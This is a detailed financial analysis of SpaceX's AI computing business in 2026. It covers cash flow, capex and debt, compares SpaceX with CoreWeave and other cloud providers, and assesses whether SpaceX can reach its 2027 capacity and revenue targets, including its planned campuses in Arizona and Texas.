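Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* put the AI segment's free cash flow at −$14 billion for 2025, which matches the segment's adjusted EBITDA minus its capex (−1.2 − 12.7). The same calculation for SpaceX as a whole gives −$14.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and −$10.8 billion for the third (8.8 − 19.6).

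SpaceX may have paid out less cash than that. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the amount SpaceX owed its suppliers rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. If all of that was for equipment SpaceX had received but not yet paid for, the outflow was closer to $6 billion, though SpaceX will still have to pay those bills.

SI's own adjusted EBITDA covered about 30% of its capex, and Starlink contributed little of the rest. Outside SI, SpaceX had adjusted EBITDA of about $3.8 billion (8.8 − 5.0) and capex of about $3.2 billion (19.6 − 16.4), which left $0.6 billion, or 4% of SI's capex. Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink, is by far the most profitable, but it and the Space segment now spend most of their cash on their own satellites and rockets.

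Most of the rest came from the June sales of shares and bonds, which left SpaceX with $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of that month, according to The Primer Desk. Its cash alone fell by $42 billion over the summer, to $51.3 billion, still about twice what its accounts show for the end of 2025. The fall was about four times the negative free cash flow, so SpaceX must have used most of the money in other ways, such as buying securities or repaying older debt.

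Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX received $3.9 billion of equipment in the first half of the year through leases from the investment firm Valor and other financing. None of this counts as capex, so the capex figures somewhat understate what the data centers cost. SpaceX also owes future payments on this equipment, which it doesn't own outright.

The cash won't last long at the pace SpaceX plans to spend. Johnsen forecast capex of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about twice the third quarter's. Even if adjusted EBITDA rose by half, to $13 billion, the shortfall would be $22 billion to $27 billion, and the $51 billion in cash would cover about two such quarters. The 3.6 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues counted as under construction in November would cost $81 billion to $124 billion in total, at the two costs per gigawatt above. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's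 goal for the end of 2027 would require at least $225 billion of computing capex that year.

Analysts expect debt to fill most of the gap. On the day of the results, Gerut reported that they expected capex to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in fiscal 2028, and debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2026 capex forecast was already too low, because SpaceX's fourth-quarter guidance brings the year's total to more than $80 billion. At an assumed rate of 6%, the interest on $350 billion of debt would be $21 billion a year.

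In August, analysts changed their 2026 forecast from a $1.5 billion net loss to a $3.1 billion profit and raised their forecast of the year's AI capex by 39%, according to Patra and Kapadia (2026) in *SpaceX postQ*. This fits the delay in depreciation, because new contracts raise profit quickly and the cost of the machines lowers it later. Investors seemed to care more about the cost. SiliconANGLE reported that capex was the figure that moved the stock that month, after SpaceX spent $18.4 billion in a quarter when analysts had expected about $13 billion.

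### A thin profit or an early one

SI's profit is small relative to the $58.8 billion it has spent. At $431 million a quarter, it earns about $1.7 billion a year, a return of about 2.9%, which is probably less than SpaceX pays to borrow. If SI, as the segment with most of the capex, were charged most of SpaceX's interest expense of about $675 million, its profit would disappear.

Skeptics also doubt that the rents will last. Beyond The Hype (2026), in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*, dismissed one-year paybacks as wishful thinking because they depend on expensive contracts that tenants can end with 90 days' notice. It expected Google to leave within weeks or months and Anthropic sometime in 2027. That is too early for Google, which can't give notice before the end of December, but the reasoning holds for later dates. MacroBusiness argued more broadly that high prices encourage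 companies to overbuild, and counted about 40 GW already under construction across the industry.

The case for patience is that the quarter included the costs of a fast expansion but only part of the income from it. Google was paying a reduced fee for machines that SpaceX had already begun to depreciate. The segment also had to hire, train models and prepare sites for tenants who hadn't arrived. Morningstar argued that the Anthropic deal proved the machines could be a business whatever happened to Grok, because it brought in money from capacity that would otherwise have sat idle.

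A segment that starts with thin profits and high capex can become very profitable once it has enough customers, as SpaceX's Connectivity segment did. Connectivity's operating margin was about 13% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, based on the figures in eToro's leaflet, and it has kept rising since.

The comparison with Starlink only partly supports the optimists. Connectivity's capex was 37% of its revenue in 2025, while SI's was 218% in the third quarter of 2026. Starlink also has more than 13 million subscribers, whereas one tenant provides two-thirds of SI's revenue. The evidence suggests that renting out the machines is profitable at today's prices. There is much weaker evidence that SpaceX will recover what it is spending now, because many of the machines it is buying will first earn rent in 2027, when the largest tenants will be free to leave.

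## How does SpaceX compare with other sellers of AI computing?

SpaceX's cloud revenue overtook that of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion, according to Fortune (2026), while SpaceX's cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's revenue rose to $3.66 billion, and SpaceX's cloud business took in an estimated $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest general cloud companies, are far bigger than either.

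### Revenue and margins

The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, but the periods differ. Only the SpaceX and CoreWeave rows cover July to September 2026. The rows for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle come from those companies' results a year earlier, so they almost certainly understate current revenue. The Nebius row is a forecast for the whole of 2026.

| Business | Period | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin |
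| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Cloud | July–September 2025 | 49.1 | 26% | – |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | July–September 2025 | 33.0 | 20% | 35% |
| Google Cloud | July–September 2025 | 15.2 | 34% | 24% |
| SpaceX, SI segment | July–September 2026 | 7.6 | 830% | 5.7% |
| CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | 3.7 | 168% | 5.7% |
| Oracle's cloud infrastructure | June–August 2025 | 3.3 | 55% | – |
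| Nebius | all of 2026 (forecast) | 3.4 | 589% | – |

The figures for CoreWeave's revenue and growth are from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The forecast for Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is an analysts' consensus that S&P Global (2026) published in June.

CoreWeave and the SI segment both had operating margins of about 5.7% (207 ÷ 3,661 and 431 ÷ 7,560, in millions of dollars). CoreWeave's is the margin on renting out chips, while the SI segment's is what remains after Grok, X and Cursor have used up most of the rental profit. The earlier estimate that SpaceX's rental business made a profit of $2.2 billion to $3.1 billion implies a margin of 41% to 49% for that business. That is probably too high, because the estimate subtracts spending on machines, power and site staff but not on salespeople or head office.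 Even so, SpaceX seems to earn far more on each dollar of rent than CoreWeave does.

CoreWeave prefers an adjusted margin, which was 10.4% for the quarter. This margin excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, so it isn't comparable with SpaceX's 5.7%.

### What the revenue totals include

Most of the revenue in the top three rows has little to do with renting AI chips. AWS sells storage, databases and ordinary computing to companies that use them to run websites and payrolls. Google Cloud includes Google's office software, and Microsoft Cloud includes the business version of Office. These products also help explain the high margins, since another Office subscription costs Microsoft very little to supply.

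A much larger share of the neoclouds' revenue comes from renting out computing. Analysts expected Nebius's core AI infrastructure business to bring in $3.3 billion of its $3.4 billion in revenue. SpaceX falls in between, because up to 28% of the SI segment's revenue came from advertising, subscriptions and Cursor.

SpaceX's place in the table barely changes if only its cloud revenue is counted. That revenue was $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion, roughly 50% to 70% more than CoreWeave's. SpaceX took in more from cloud in three months than analysts expected Nebius to take in all year. Google Cloud had more than twice SpaceX's cloud revenue a year earlier.

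Oracle is the only seller whose position in this comparison could change. If its cloud infrastructure business had kept growing at 55%, it would have taken in about $5.1 billion in June to August 2026. But in September 2025 Oracle forecast faster growth, with $32 billion of revenue from that business in the fiscal year that began in June 2026. That averages $8 billion a quarter, though the early quarters would presumably be lower. SpaceX's $7.56 billion of segment revenue would probably exceed Oracle's first quarter under that forecast, but SpaceX's cloud revenue alone might not.

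SpaceX's lead over CoreWeave also depends on one customer, Anthropic. Without it, SpaceX's cloud revenue would have been between $0.4 billion and $1.3 billion, at most about a third of CoreWeave's.

### Revenue per gigawatt

SpaceX and CoreWeave ended September with almost the same computing capacity. SpaceX had 1.7 GW of nameplate compute, and CoreWeave had a little over 1.7 GW of "active power", after adding about 0.2 GW during the quarter. CoreWeave's annualized revenue was about $9 billion per gigawatt of average capacity ($3.66 billion × 4 ÷ 1.6 GW).

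| Measure | Revenue per gigawatt, annualized |
| --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, all active power | about $9 billion |
| SpaceX, cloud revenue over all installed capacity | $14–16 billion |
| SpaceX, cloud revenue over rented capacity only | a little over $30 billion |

All three figures are estimates. The same calculation would mean little for AWS, Microsoft or Google, because so much of their revenue comes from other products. It also doesn't work for Nebius, because its published figure of more than 4 GW is a target for power under contract at the end of 2026 and gives little indication of how much is running.

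CoreWeave and SpaceX may also measure power differently. SpaceX counts the power its servers are rated to draw. If CoreWeave's active power also includes cooling and electrical losses, its servers could account for as little as 1.1 GW of its average, based on Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.4. CoreWeave would then earn almost $13 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion that MacroBusiness gave for a neocloud's long-term contracts. That would nearly close the gap with SpaceX's whole fleet, but the machines SpaceX rents out would still earn more than twice as much per gigawatt.

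Most of that difference probably comes from when each company signed its contracts. SpaceX began renting out computing in May 2026, during a shortage. CoreWeave is still serving contracts from earlier years at those years' prices, and it charges current prices only on new or renewed contracts. According to Global Data Center Hub, CoreWeave's management told analysts that prices rose about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. A customer who signed in September therefore paid almost 40% more than one who signed in June (1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375).

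CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt is now catching up. Its revenue rose 42% between the second quarter and the third, while its active power rose only about 13%. This is partly because CoreWeave collected a full quarter's rent for the first time on machines it switched on in June. But the company also raised its 2026 revenue and profit forecasts while keeping its forecast for active power at a little over 1.85 GW. Global Data Center Hub attributed the improvement to price and product mix.

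SpaceX's newer chips also help, because they do more computing per watt and customers pay for computing rather than power. CoreWeave still rents out chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and from the older Ampere generation.

Rental prices for those older chips rose 30% to 50% during the quarter. This is useful evidence of how long AI chips keep earning money, but it comes from remarks on an earnings call and reflects a shortage. Old chips rent well when customers can't get new ones, and they would stop renting well once supply caught up.

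At CoreWeave's prices, SpaceX's SI segment would have lost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion in the quarter. The 0.65 to 0.8 GW of capacity it rented out would have earned $9 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, or $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion of cloud revenue for the quarter.

### How SpaceX and CoreWeave run the same business

The two companies buy the same kind of chip from the same supplier and rent it to some of the same kinds of customer, but their accounts look quite different. The figures below are for the third quarter, in billions of dollars unless marked otherwise.

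| | SpaceX | CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex on AI computing | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Capex ÷ revenue from the business | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Contracted future revenue | 14.1 (cloud agreements closed in the second quarter) | 132.5 |
| Operating income, whole company | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| Interest expense, whole company | about 0.68 | 0.85 |

#### Chips, buildings and power

SpaceX owns most of its chips and leases some through Valor. It builds its own data centers and generates much of their electricity. CoreWeave also owns its chips, but it has mostly leased its buildings and relied on other companies for power.

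This makes CoreWeave slower to turn a signed deal into a working site. It had more than 4.6 GW of power under contract at the end of September, of which about 2.9 GW was not yet running. More than 1.3 GW of its contracted power is outside the United States, in countries such as India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that the usual difficulty in India and Indonesia is getting grid connections, transmission lines and permits on time, which CoreWeave doesn't control.

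SpaceX avoids much of that wait by using gas turbines, but a lawsuit over them could force it to switch some off. Tenants at Colossus II therefore face less risk of their machines arriving late than CoreWeave's tenants do, but more risk of losing power they already have.

CoreWeave spends more on capex per dollar of revenue than SpaceX does, even though it leases its buildings. This is partly because its older contracts bring in less per gigawatt and partly because it took delivery of equipment early. Its capex for the quarter was $1 billion above the top of its forecast.

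#### How long customers are committed

CoreWeave sells computing on multi-year contracts, including a six-year contract that Meta signed in 2025, worth up to $14.2 billion, according to Parameter (2025). Nebius has a five-year agreement with Meta worth up to $27 billion. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google have terms of about three years, but each customer can leave after paying the full fee for roughly six months.

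Relative to revenue, SpaceX's backlog is much smaller than CoreWeave's. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog equals nine years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. If all 4.6 GW of its contracted power were running and earning $9 billion per gigawatt a year, the backlog would equal a little over three years of revenue. The $14.1 billion that SiliconANGLE reported for SpaceX's cloud agreements equals six to nine months of its cloud revenue. SpaceX has signed more contracts since then, but the firm part of those also covers a short period.

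SpaceX gets a higher price in return for that uncertainty. A company with six-year contracts can't raise its prices when chips become scarce. CoreWeave's management credited short-term contracts with improving its margin in the third quarter, but didn't say how much of its revenue comes from them.

If rents fall, the advantage shifts to CoreWeave, because its customers would still owe the old price while SpaceX's could give notice and rent more cheaply elsewhere. But an AI company that runs out of money can't honor a six-year agreement, so contracts counted in the backlog may not be paid in full.

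#### Dependence on the largest customer

Relying on one customer is common in this industry. Anthropic provided 67% of the SI segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft provided a similar share of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, 62%, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. CoreWeave has since added large contracts with Meta and OpenAI. Meta's agreement with Nebius could account for up to 60% of Nebius's long-term business, which S&P Global put at $45 billion. Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which press reports valued at $300 billion in September 2025, was about two-thirds of Oracle's $455 billion backlog at the time.

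SpaceX is more exposed than these companies in that its largest customer can leave in 2027. But it is less reliant on a single customer, since Anthropic provided only 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, and Starlink's subscription revenue doesn't depend on who rents the chips in Memphis.

#### Who pays for the growth

Amazon, Microsoft and Google pay for data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses, as Global Data Center Hub noted, but neither CoreWeave nor SpaceX can do that.

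CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, at an average cost that its management put at 7.9% a year. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company's third-quarter interest bill was four times its operating income, and that its net loss was $709 million, compared with $110 million a year earlier. Interest should exceed operating income again in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave expects interest of at least $1.05 billion for that quarter, and its full-year forecast implies adjusted operating income of no more than $847 million.

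More and more of CoreWeave's money comes from customers who pay for computing before they receive it. These advances came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Its operations generated $2.0 billion of cash in total, so without the advances they would have used up cash even before CoreWeave bought any equipment. It expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Borrowing that much at its average rate would cost about $0.7 billion a year in interest, so the advances are valuable unless customers got a discount in exchange. CoreWeave then has to deliver the prepaid computing on schedule without receiving any more cash for it.

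Long contracts also help CoreWeave borrow. It plans a loan backed by customer contracts at an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds (bonds from companies that rating agencies consider risky). On $10 billion of debt, the lower rate would save roughly $0.7 billion a year. SpaceX's cloud agreements would be weaker security for such a loan, because a lender can count on only a few months of rent. Lenders accept shorter contracts on some terms, though. During the quarter, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan designed for such contracts.

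SpaceX has so far relied mainly on shareholders for funding. The shares and bonds it sold in June raised about $111 billion, more than twice CoreWeave's total debt. Over three-quarters of that was share capital, which SpaceX does not have to repay. Its operating income was about four times its interest expense. In late October, Musk said SpaceX had also completed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs, most of which it can repay early, according to a headline linked from 杨's article. That is not far below CoreWeave's total debt at the end of September.

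CoreWeave's experience partly supports Musk's claim that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company doesn't intend to issue more unsecured debt (debt not backed by specific assets) through 2027 at current yields. But CoreWeave also raised $4.2 billion during the quarter from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and it expects an investment-grade rating for its next loan. Lenders will still finance a neocloud when they get a claim on its customers' payments or a chance to own part of the company.

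### Is SpaceX already a leading AI cloud?

SpaceX took in more revenue from renting out AI machines than CoreWeave, with about the same capacity, and far more than Nebius. Its cloud revenue grew by at least $3.8 billion in one quarter, which is more than CoreWeave's entire revenue.

According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk told analysts in August that the company believed it was building AI computing capacity at scale faster than anyone else. In the third quarter, SpaceX added about 0.3 GW and CoreWeave about 0.2 GW. These figures don't show whether SpaceX also outpaced Amazon or Microsoft, which each build at many sites at once. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone is about as large as Colossus II.

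SpaceX is weaker in committed demand, where CoreWeave has several times as much, and in number of customers. A general cloud company serves many thousands of businesses, including small ones that rent a few machines for an afternoon. SpaceX has three known tenants, and its revenue would be quite ordinary without the largest. It leads in renting very large blocks of new chips to AI developers at short notice. That business was unusually lucrative in mid-2026, but it is a small part of what AWS or Google Cloud does.

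### Is SpaceX a neocloud with a rocket company attached?

Some commentary on the company supports this description. 杨 wrote that Musk was turning SpaceX's AI business into a neocloud, and Engadget, quoted by The Next Web, said that SpaceX's second-quarter accounts read like "the financials of an AI company in 2026".

SpaceX's spending fits the description best. The SI segment accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion of capex in the third quarter, or 84%. Revenue fits it less well. Renting out computers brought in between 37% and 43% of SpaceX's revenue, which probably makes it the largest single business, slightly ahead of Connectivity at 36%. If the estimate for the rental business is right, its profit was about the same as Connectivity's $2.4 billion, but the published accounts don't show this because they combine it with losses elsewhere in the SI segment.

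SpaceX also keeps around half of its machines for its own models. A company that mainly rents out chips would have little reason to do this.

The label matters because many people expect neoclouds to fare badly. The research firm Gartner forecasts that more than 80% of them will lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes. An analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" in a quarter when its revenue rose 168%. If all of CoreWeave's tenants left, it would have almost no revenue to pay the interest on its $46.9 billion of debt. SpaceX in the same situation would still have Starlink, whose segment earned more than three times SpaceX's interest expense in the third quarter. That margin will shrink if SpaceX borrows as much as analysts expect.

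## Can the segment grow as fast as SpaceX says?

SpaceX will probably come close to its revenue target for December 2026, because it has already signed most of the contracts it needs. Its targets for the end of 2027 are much harder to meet. It would have to install about six times its September computing capacity in one year, and find customers willing to pay shortage prices for nearly all of it.

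### The targets

The table compares SpaceX's targets with its position in the third quarter, when its revenue came to $58.3 billion a year (14.575 × 4).

| Target | Date | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion annualized revenue | December 2026 | $58.3 billion | 1.7 times |
| 2.5–3 GW of compute | end of 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.5–1.8 times |
| about 13 GW of compute | end of 2027 | 1.7 GW | 7.6 times |
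| $500 billion to $1 trillion annualized revenue | end of 2027 | $58.3 billion | 8.6–17 times |

Both revenue targets cover the whole company, including Starlink and rockets, not just the SI segment. On the August call, Johnsen defined the first as an annualized run rate based on expected December revenue, with Cursor included. SpaceX would reach it with $8.33 billion of revenue in that month.

Some reports describe the targets differently. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October call, renders "ARR" as annual recurring revenue. That term normally covers subscriptions and other renewing income, so it would exclude most rocket launches. Johnsen's definition is the better guide to the December target, and Musk gave no separate definition for the 2027 target.

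Musk was more confident about capacity than about revenue. According to the translation, he expects 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of 2026, is fairly confident of adding 10 GW in 2027, and would be surprised to end that year with less than 13 GW. He said only that SpaceX might reach the revenue range.

The targets have risen quickly. In August, Musk expected a little over 2 GW at the end of 2026 and closer to 10 GW than 5 GW a year later. He also expected $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, with some chance of reaching it in 2029. The top of the October range is a $1 trillion run rate in December 2027. At that rate, the company would take in $1 trillion in 2028 without further growth, two years earlier than Musk had forecast 11 weeks before.

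SpaceX has had to revise recent forecasts both up and down. In August, Johnsen expected capex in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion, but by October he expected about twice that in the fourth quarter. Musk said in August that Starship would probably fly at least once a day within a year, but in October he expected two flights a week in the second half of 2027.

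### December 2026

Company revenue has to grow by about 14% a month from the middle of the third quarter to reach the December target. It grew by about 23% a month between the second quarter and the third, so growth could slow considerably and revenue would still reach the target.

The known contracts account for most of the increase. This estimate of December revenue assumes that Connectivity keeps growing 22% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and that advertising, Grok and the Space segment don't grow.

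| Source | December revenue ($ billion) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | revised contract |
| Google and Reflection AI | 1.1 | full monthly fees |
| Cursor | 0.3 | $4 billion a year |
| Grok, X subscriptions and data | 0.1–0.3 | third-quarter estimate |
| Advertising | 0.2 | third-quarter average |
| Connectivity | 2.3 | continued growth |
| Space | 0.6 | third-quarter average |
| Total | 7.7–7.9 | |

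That comes to $92 billion to $95 billion a year, slightly short of the target. Growth at Cursor, another tenant or a busy month for rocket launches could make up the difference. The SI segment would bring in about $4.9 billion in the month, almost twice its monthly average in the third quarter.

The estimate is based on a guess that the $6.7 billion of cloud business SpaceX signed in July was part of Anthropic's revised terms. If that business came from another customer, it would add about $1.1 billion a month and take the run rate to roughly $107 billion. Musk said in August that the $100 billion was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would reach it if it did basically nothing more, which suggests he was counting on contracts already signed.

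The capacity target for December also looks achievable, though SpaceX would have to add 0.8 to 1.3 GW in one quarter after adding 0.3 GW in the previous one. Musk expected to install about 200,000 GB300 chips in each remaining month of the year, which is 0.4 GW a month at 2 kilowatts per chip. Two months at that rate would bring the total to 2.5 GW and three to 2.9 GW, which matches his range.

SpaceX has no known tenants for much of this capacity. The estimate that SpaceX would keep 0.75 GW for itself in December was based on the August forecast of just over 2 GW. If it has 2.5 to 3 GW instead, and the known tenants still use about 1.25 GW, 1.25 to 1.75 GW is left for Grok, Cursor and customers that SpaceX has not yet announced.

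### What the 2027 revenue target requires

If SpaceX reaches a run rate of $100 billion in December 2026, it would still have to grow fivefold in a year to reach the bottom of its range and tenfold to reach the top. Fivefold growth requires growth of 14% a month for twelve months, the same pace it needs for the last four months of 2026.

How much each gigawatt would have to earn depends on SpaceX's other revenue. On the estimates above, everything except computing and Grok will bring in revenue at an annual rate of about $40 billion in December 2026. If that grows to $70 billion, computing and Grok together would have to bring in $430 billion to $930 billion a year, or $33 billion to $72 billion for each of the 13 GW.

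| Revenue per gigawatt | Where the figure comes from | SpaceX's total revenue with 13 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 billion | SpaceX's cloud revenue over all its capacity, third quarter | $265 billion |
| $30 billion | the capacity it rented out, third quarter | $460 billion |
| $50 billion | the Google contract | $720 billion |

SpaceX could reach $500 billion if all 13 GW earned slightly more per gigawatt than its rented machines do now. But about half of its machines earned no rent in the third quarter. Chips it installs in the last weeks of 2027 would also count toward the 13 GW while adding little or nothing to December's revenue.

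In August, Musk guessed that Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin, would earn $30 to $50 per watt, presumably per year, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated $40 billion to $50 billion a year, according to the Israeli business site Calcalist. Huang sells the chips, so he has a reason to make them look lucrative. But even at his highest figure, SpaceX would fall almost $300 billion short of $1 trillion.

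At the $37 billion per gigawatt used earlier, SpaceX could reach $1 trillion with 13 GW only if its machines earned back their cost in about six months. Musk raised that possibility on the October call, but said only that it was "not impossible" (Prior, 2026, *Elon Musk Calls AI Overcapacity Talk "Ridiculous" On SpaceX (SPCX) Earnings Call*). The top of the range therefore depends on a price that Musk didn't predict.

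SpaceX's most enthusiastic outside analysts, Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a lower figure. They associated 10 GW in 2027 with a run rate of more than $300 billion, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 13 GW would produce about $390 billion.

### Can SpaceX build 13 gigawatts?

Knuhtsen and colleagues think the segment can grow as fast as SpaceX says. By early November, they had found 3.6 GW under construction at several sites and identified more than 9 GW in all. They compared SpaceX's goal to building as much data-center capacity in a year and a half as Google has built since 1999.

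SemiAnalysis's count deserves some weight because the firm looks for construction in satellite images and local filings instead of relying on SpaceX's word. In September 2025, it called Colossus II the world's first gigawatt data center, when many people still regarded on-site gas power as an experiment. But SemiAnalysis isn't disinterested, since it sells its data to investors and had publicly defended the 10 GW goal before Musk raised it.

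That count still leaves SpaceX short. If all 9 GW is new, SpaceX would have about 10.7 GW, including what it had installed in September. If the 9 GW includes existing machines, the shortfall is 4 GW. But SpaceX now builds quickly enough that it has time to start more sites. One new building in Memphis took about five months, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect another, just across the state line in Mississippi, to take about four. At that speed, a building that SpaceX starts in the summer of 2027 could open by December.

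#### Chips

To install 10 GW of chips in a year, SpaceX would have to install them about twice as fast as it does now if each draws 2 kilowatts. Musk said the pace of about 200,000 chips a month would continue into 2027, but a year at that pace comes to 2.4 million chips, which would use only 4.8 GW. For them to use 10 GW, each would have to draw more than 4 kilowatts. Rubin chips may well need more power than the GB300, but SpaceX would probably also have to install more chips each month.

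SpaceX has decided to build only with Nvidia chips. In August, Musk said SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia that it would receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. This is weaker than a published order, though Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that an order for 5 to 10 GW was circulating among suppliers in June.

Paying for the growth would be just as hard. The chips and buildings for ten gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion. The SI segment's adjusted EBITDA was $4.95 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界, and a year at that rate would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

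#### Electricity

By October, Musk considered power, cooling and electrical equipment a tighter limit than chips. To allow for delays, SpaceX is planning more power and cooling than it needs. It is aiming for 20 GW, and in August Musk expected about a quarter of the projects to run late, which would leave 15 GW. He would rather have idle turbines than idle chips, because GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them.

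So far, SpaceX doesn't have that margin. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted more than 8 GW of power under Musk's control, less than his planned data centers would need.

With cooling and losses, 10 GW of computing needs up to 14 GW of electricity. *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied for Texas air permits for 35 mobile gas turbines near Starbase, its company town, that would together produce about 750 MW. Producing 14 GW would take about 650 turbines of that size. SpaceX will get some of its power from the grid and can buy larger turbines, but each big gas plant needs permits, and the company is already being sued over plants it built without permits near Memphis.

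### The campuses in Arizona and Texas

SpaceX plans to spend more than $74 billion on two new campuses, one in Cochise County, Arizona, and one at Starbase, Texas. Public bodies in both places are due to vote on 9 December 2026 (Giella, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*, 2026). The Arizona vote is about permission to build, and the Texas vote is about tax.

At the costs per gigawatt used earlier, $74 billion would pay for 2 to 3.3 GW, or up to a third of what SpaceX wants to add in 2027. This assumes the published prices include the chips.

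#### Cochise County

The Arizona campus, Colossus 3, would cost $50 billion and stand near the small city of Willcox, according to *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026). Cochise County's Planning and Zoning Commission will decide whether to grant a special-use permit. Its decision is final unless someone appeals to the county's Board of Supervisors.

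County planners recommend approval with 13 conditions, as De Leon (2026) explained in *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*. Some would help SpaceX build quickly. It could work around the clock, and its computer buildings could be 40 feet tall instead of the usual 30. Other conditions could slow it down:

- SpaceX would build in four stages and couldn't connect any of them until two local power cooperatives confirmed that the electricity was available.
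- It couldn't drill wells for the site or cool the machines with groundwater.
- Before getting its first building permit, it would have to agree with the supervisors on who pays for roads and emergency services.

The power condition matters most for the 2027 target. SpaceX has said it would pay about $3.6 billion for power lines and substations, which suggests the local grid needs a lot of work. Even if the commission approves the campus in December, SpaceX could still have to wait for electricity.

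SpaceX made a similar distinction after Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to wait until state and federal agencies finished their reviews. The company told the commission that the vote would decide whether, where and on what conditions it could build, but would not switch on the power, according to De Leon's *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026).

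The supervisors sided with the company on the timing. On 1 December they voted 3–0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from a private citizen outside the county, De Leon reported in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026). Opponents who lose on 9 December would have to appeal to the same three supervisors.

County staff received more than 1,000 comments on the project and described them as "overwhelmingly opposed". The state wildlife agency asked SpaceX not to build from October through March, when tens of thousands of cranes winter nearby. That would have stopped work for half of each year, but the planners left it out of their conditions.

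In their report, the planners recommended approval for 747 acres and noted that SpaceX owned or was buying about 1,351. On 5 December, Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026) reported that the company had filed a new application for more than 1,300 acres after public comment closed. The article is unsigned and calls the request a rezoning, whereas De Leon describes a permit. The two accounts may still be compatible, because the planners' conditions would let county staff add land later without another vote. The hearing was still scheduled as of 5 December.

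#### Starbase

SpaceX plans a gas-fired power plant and a "super-compute facility" on 444 acres in Texas. The $24 billion price covers only the first phase. SpaceX says the site will generate its own electricity, which would avoid the wait for grid power that the company faces in Arizona.

On 9 December, the Starbase City Commission will consider waiving all property tax on the project for ten years. Two of its three members work for SpaceX, including the mayor, who is a vice president at the company (Greenwood, 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). The neighboring city of Brownsville removed the land from its city limits earlier in 2026 at SpaceX's request (Ardary, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed*).

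But in November the commissioners of Cameron County, which includes Starbase, voted 3–2 against opening talks on a tax break from the county, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026).

Neither vote seems likely to stop construction. SpaceX says the project has already created more than 3,000 construction jobs, and a $24 billion project that will earn high rents because of the shortage probably doesn't depend on a city tax break. The air permits for the turbines are a bigger risk. Texas will also have a new governor in January, Gina Hinojosa, who has criticized the state's data-center boom.

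### Orbital data centers and Terafab

SpaceX plans to start launching its Starmind computing satellites in 2027, a year earlier than it told investors in its prospectus. Each will carry a version of Nvidia's NVL72, a computer with 72 GPUs. If each GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, one satellite provides roughly 0.14 MW, and a gigawatt would take about 7,000 satellites. The satellites also need Starship to launch them, and it first reached orbit in September 2026. They earned nothing in 2026 and can hardly supply much of the 13 GW.

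SpaceX and Tesla plan to make their own chips in Texas, in a project called Terafab. Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, described two factories in Austin, one for Tesla's cars and robots and the other for data centers in space. Knuhtsen and colleagues place the project in Grimes County and expect the site to include a data center that SpaceX will rent to other companies. Neither source gives a date for the first chips. All of SpaceX's 2026 rental income came from Nvidia machines, and its plans for 2027 also rely on Nvidia.

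### Will customers pay for it?

On the October call, Musk dismissed fears of overcapacity as "ridiculous". Lenders seem less sure than he is that the shortage will last. A week before the call, he had posted "Yikes" about the rising yields on CoreWeave's bonds, and shares in neoclouds fell sharply, Prior reported.

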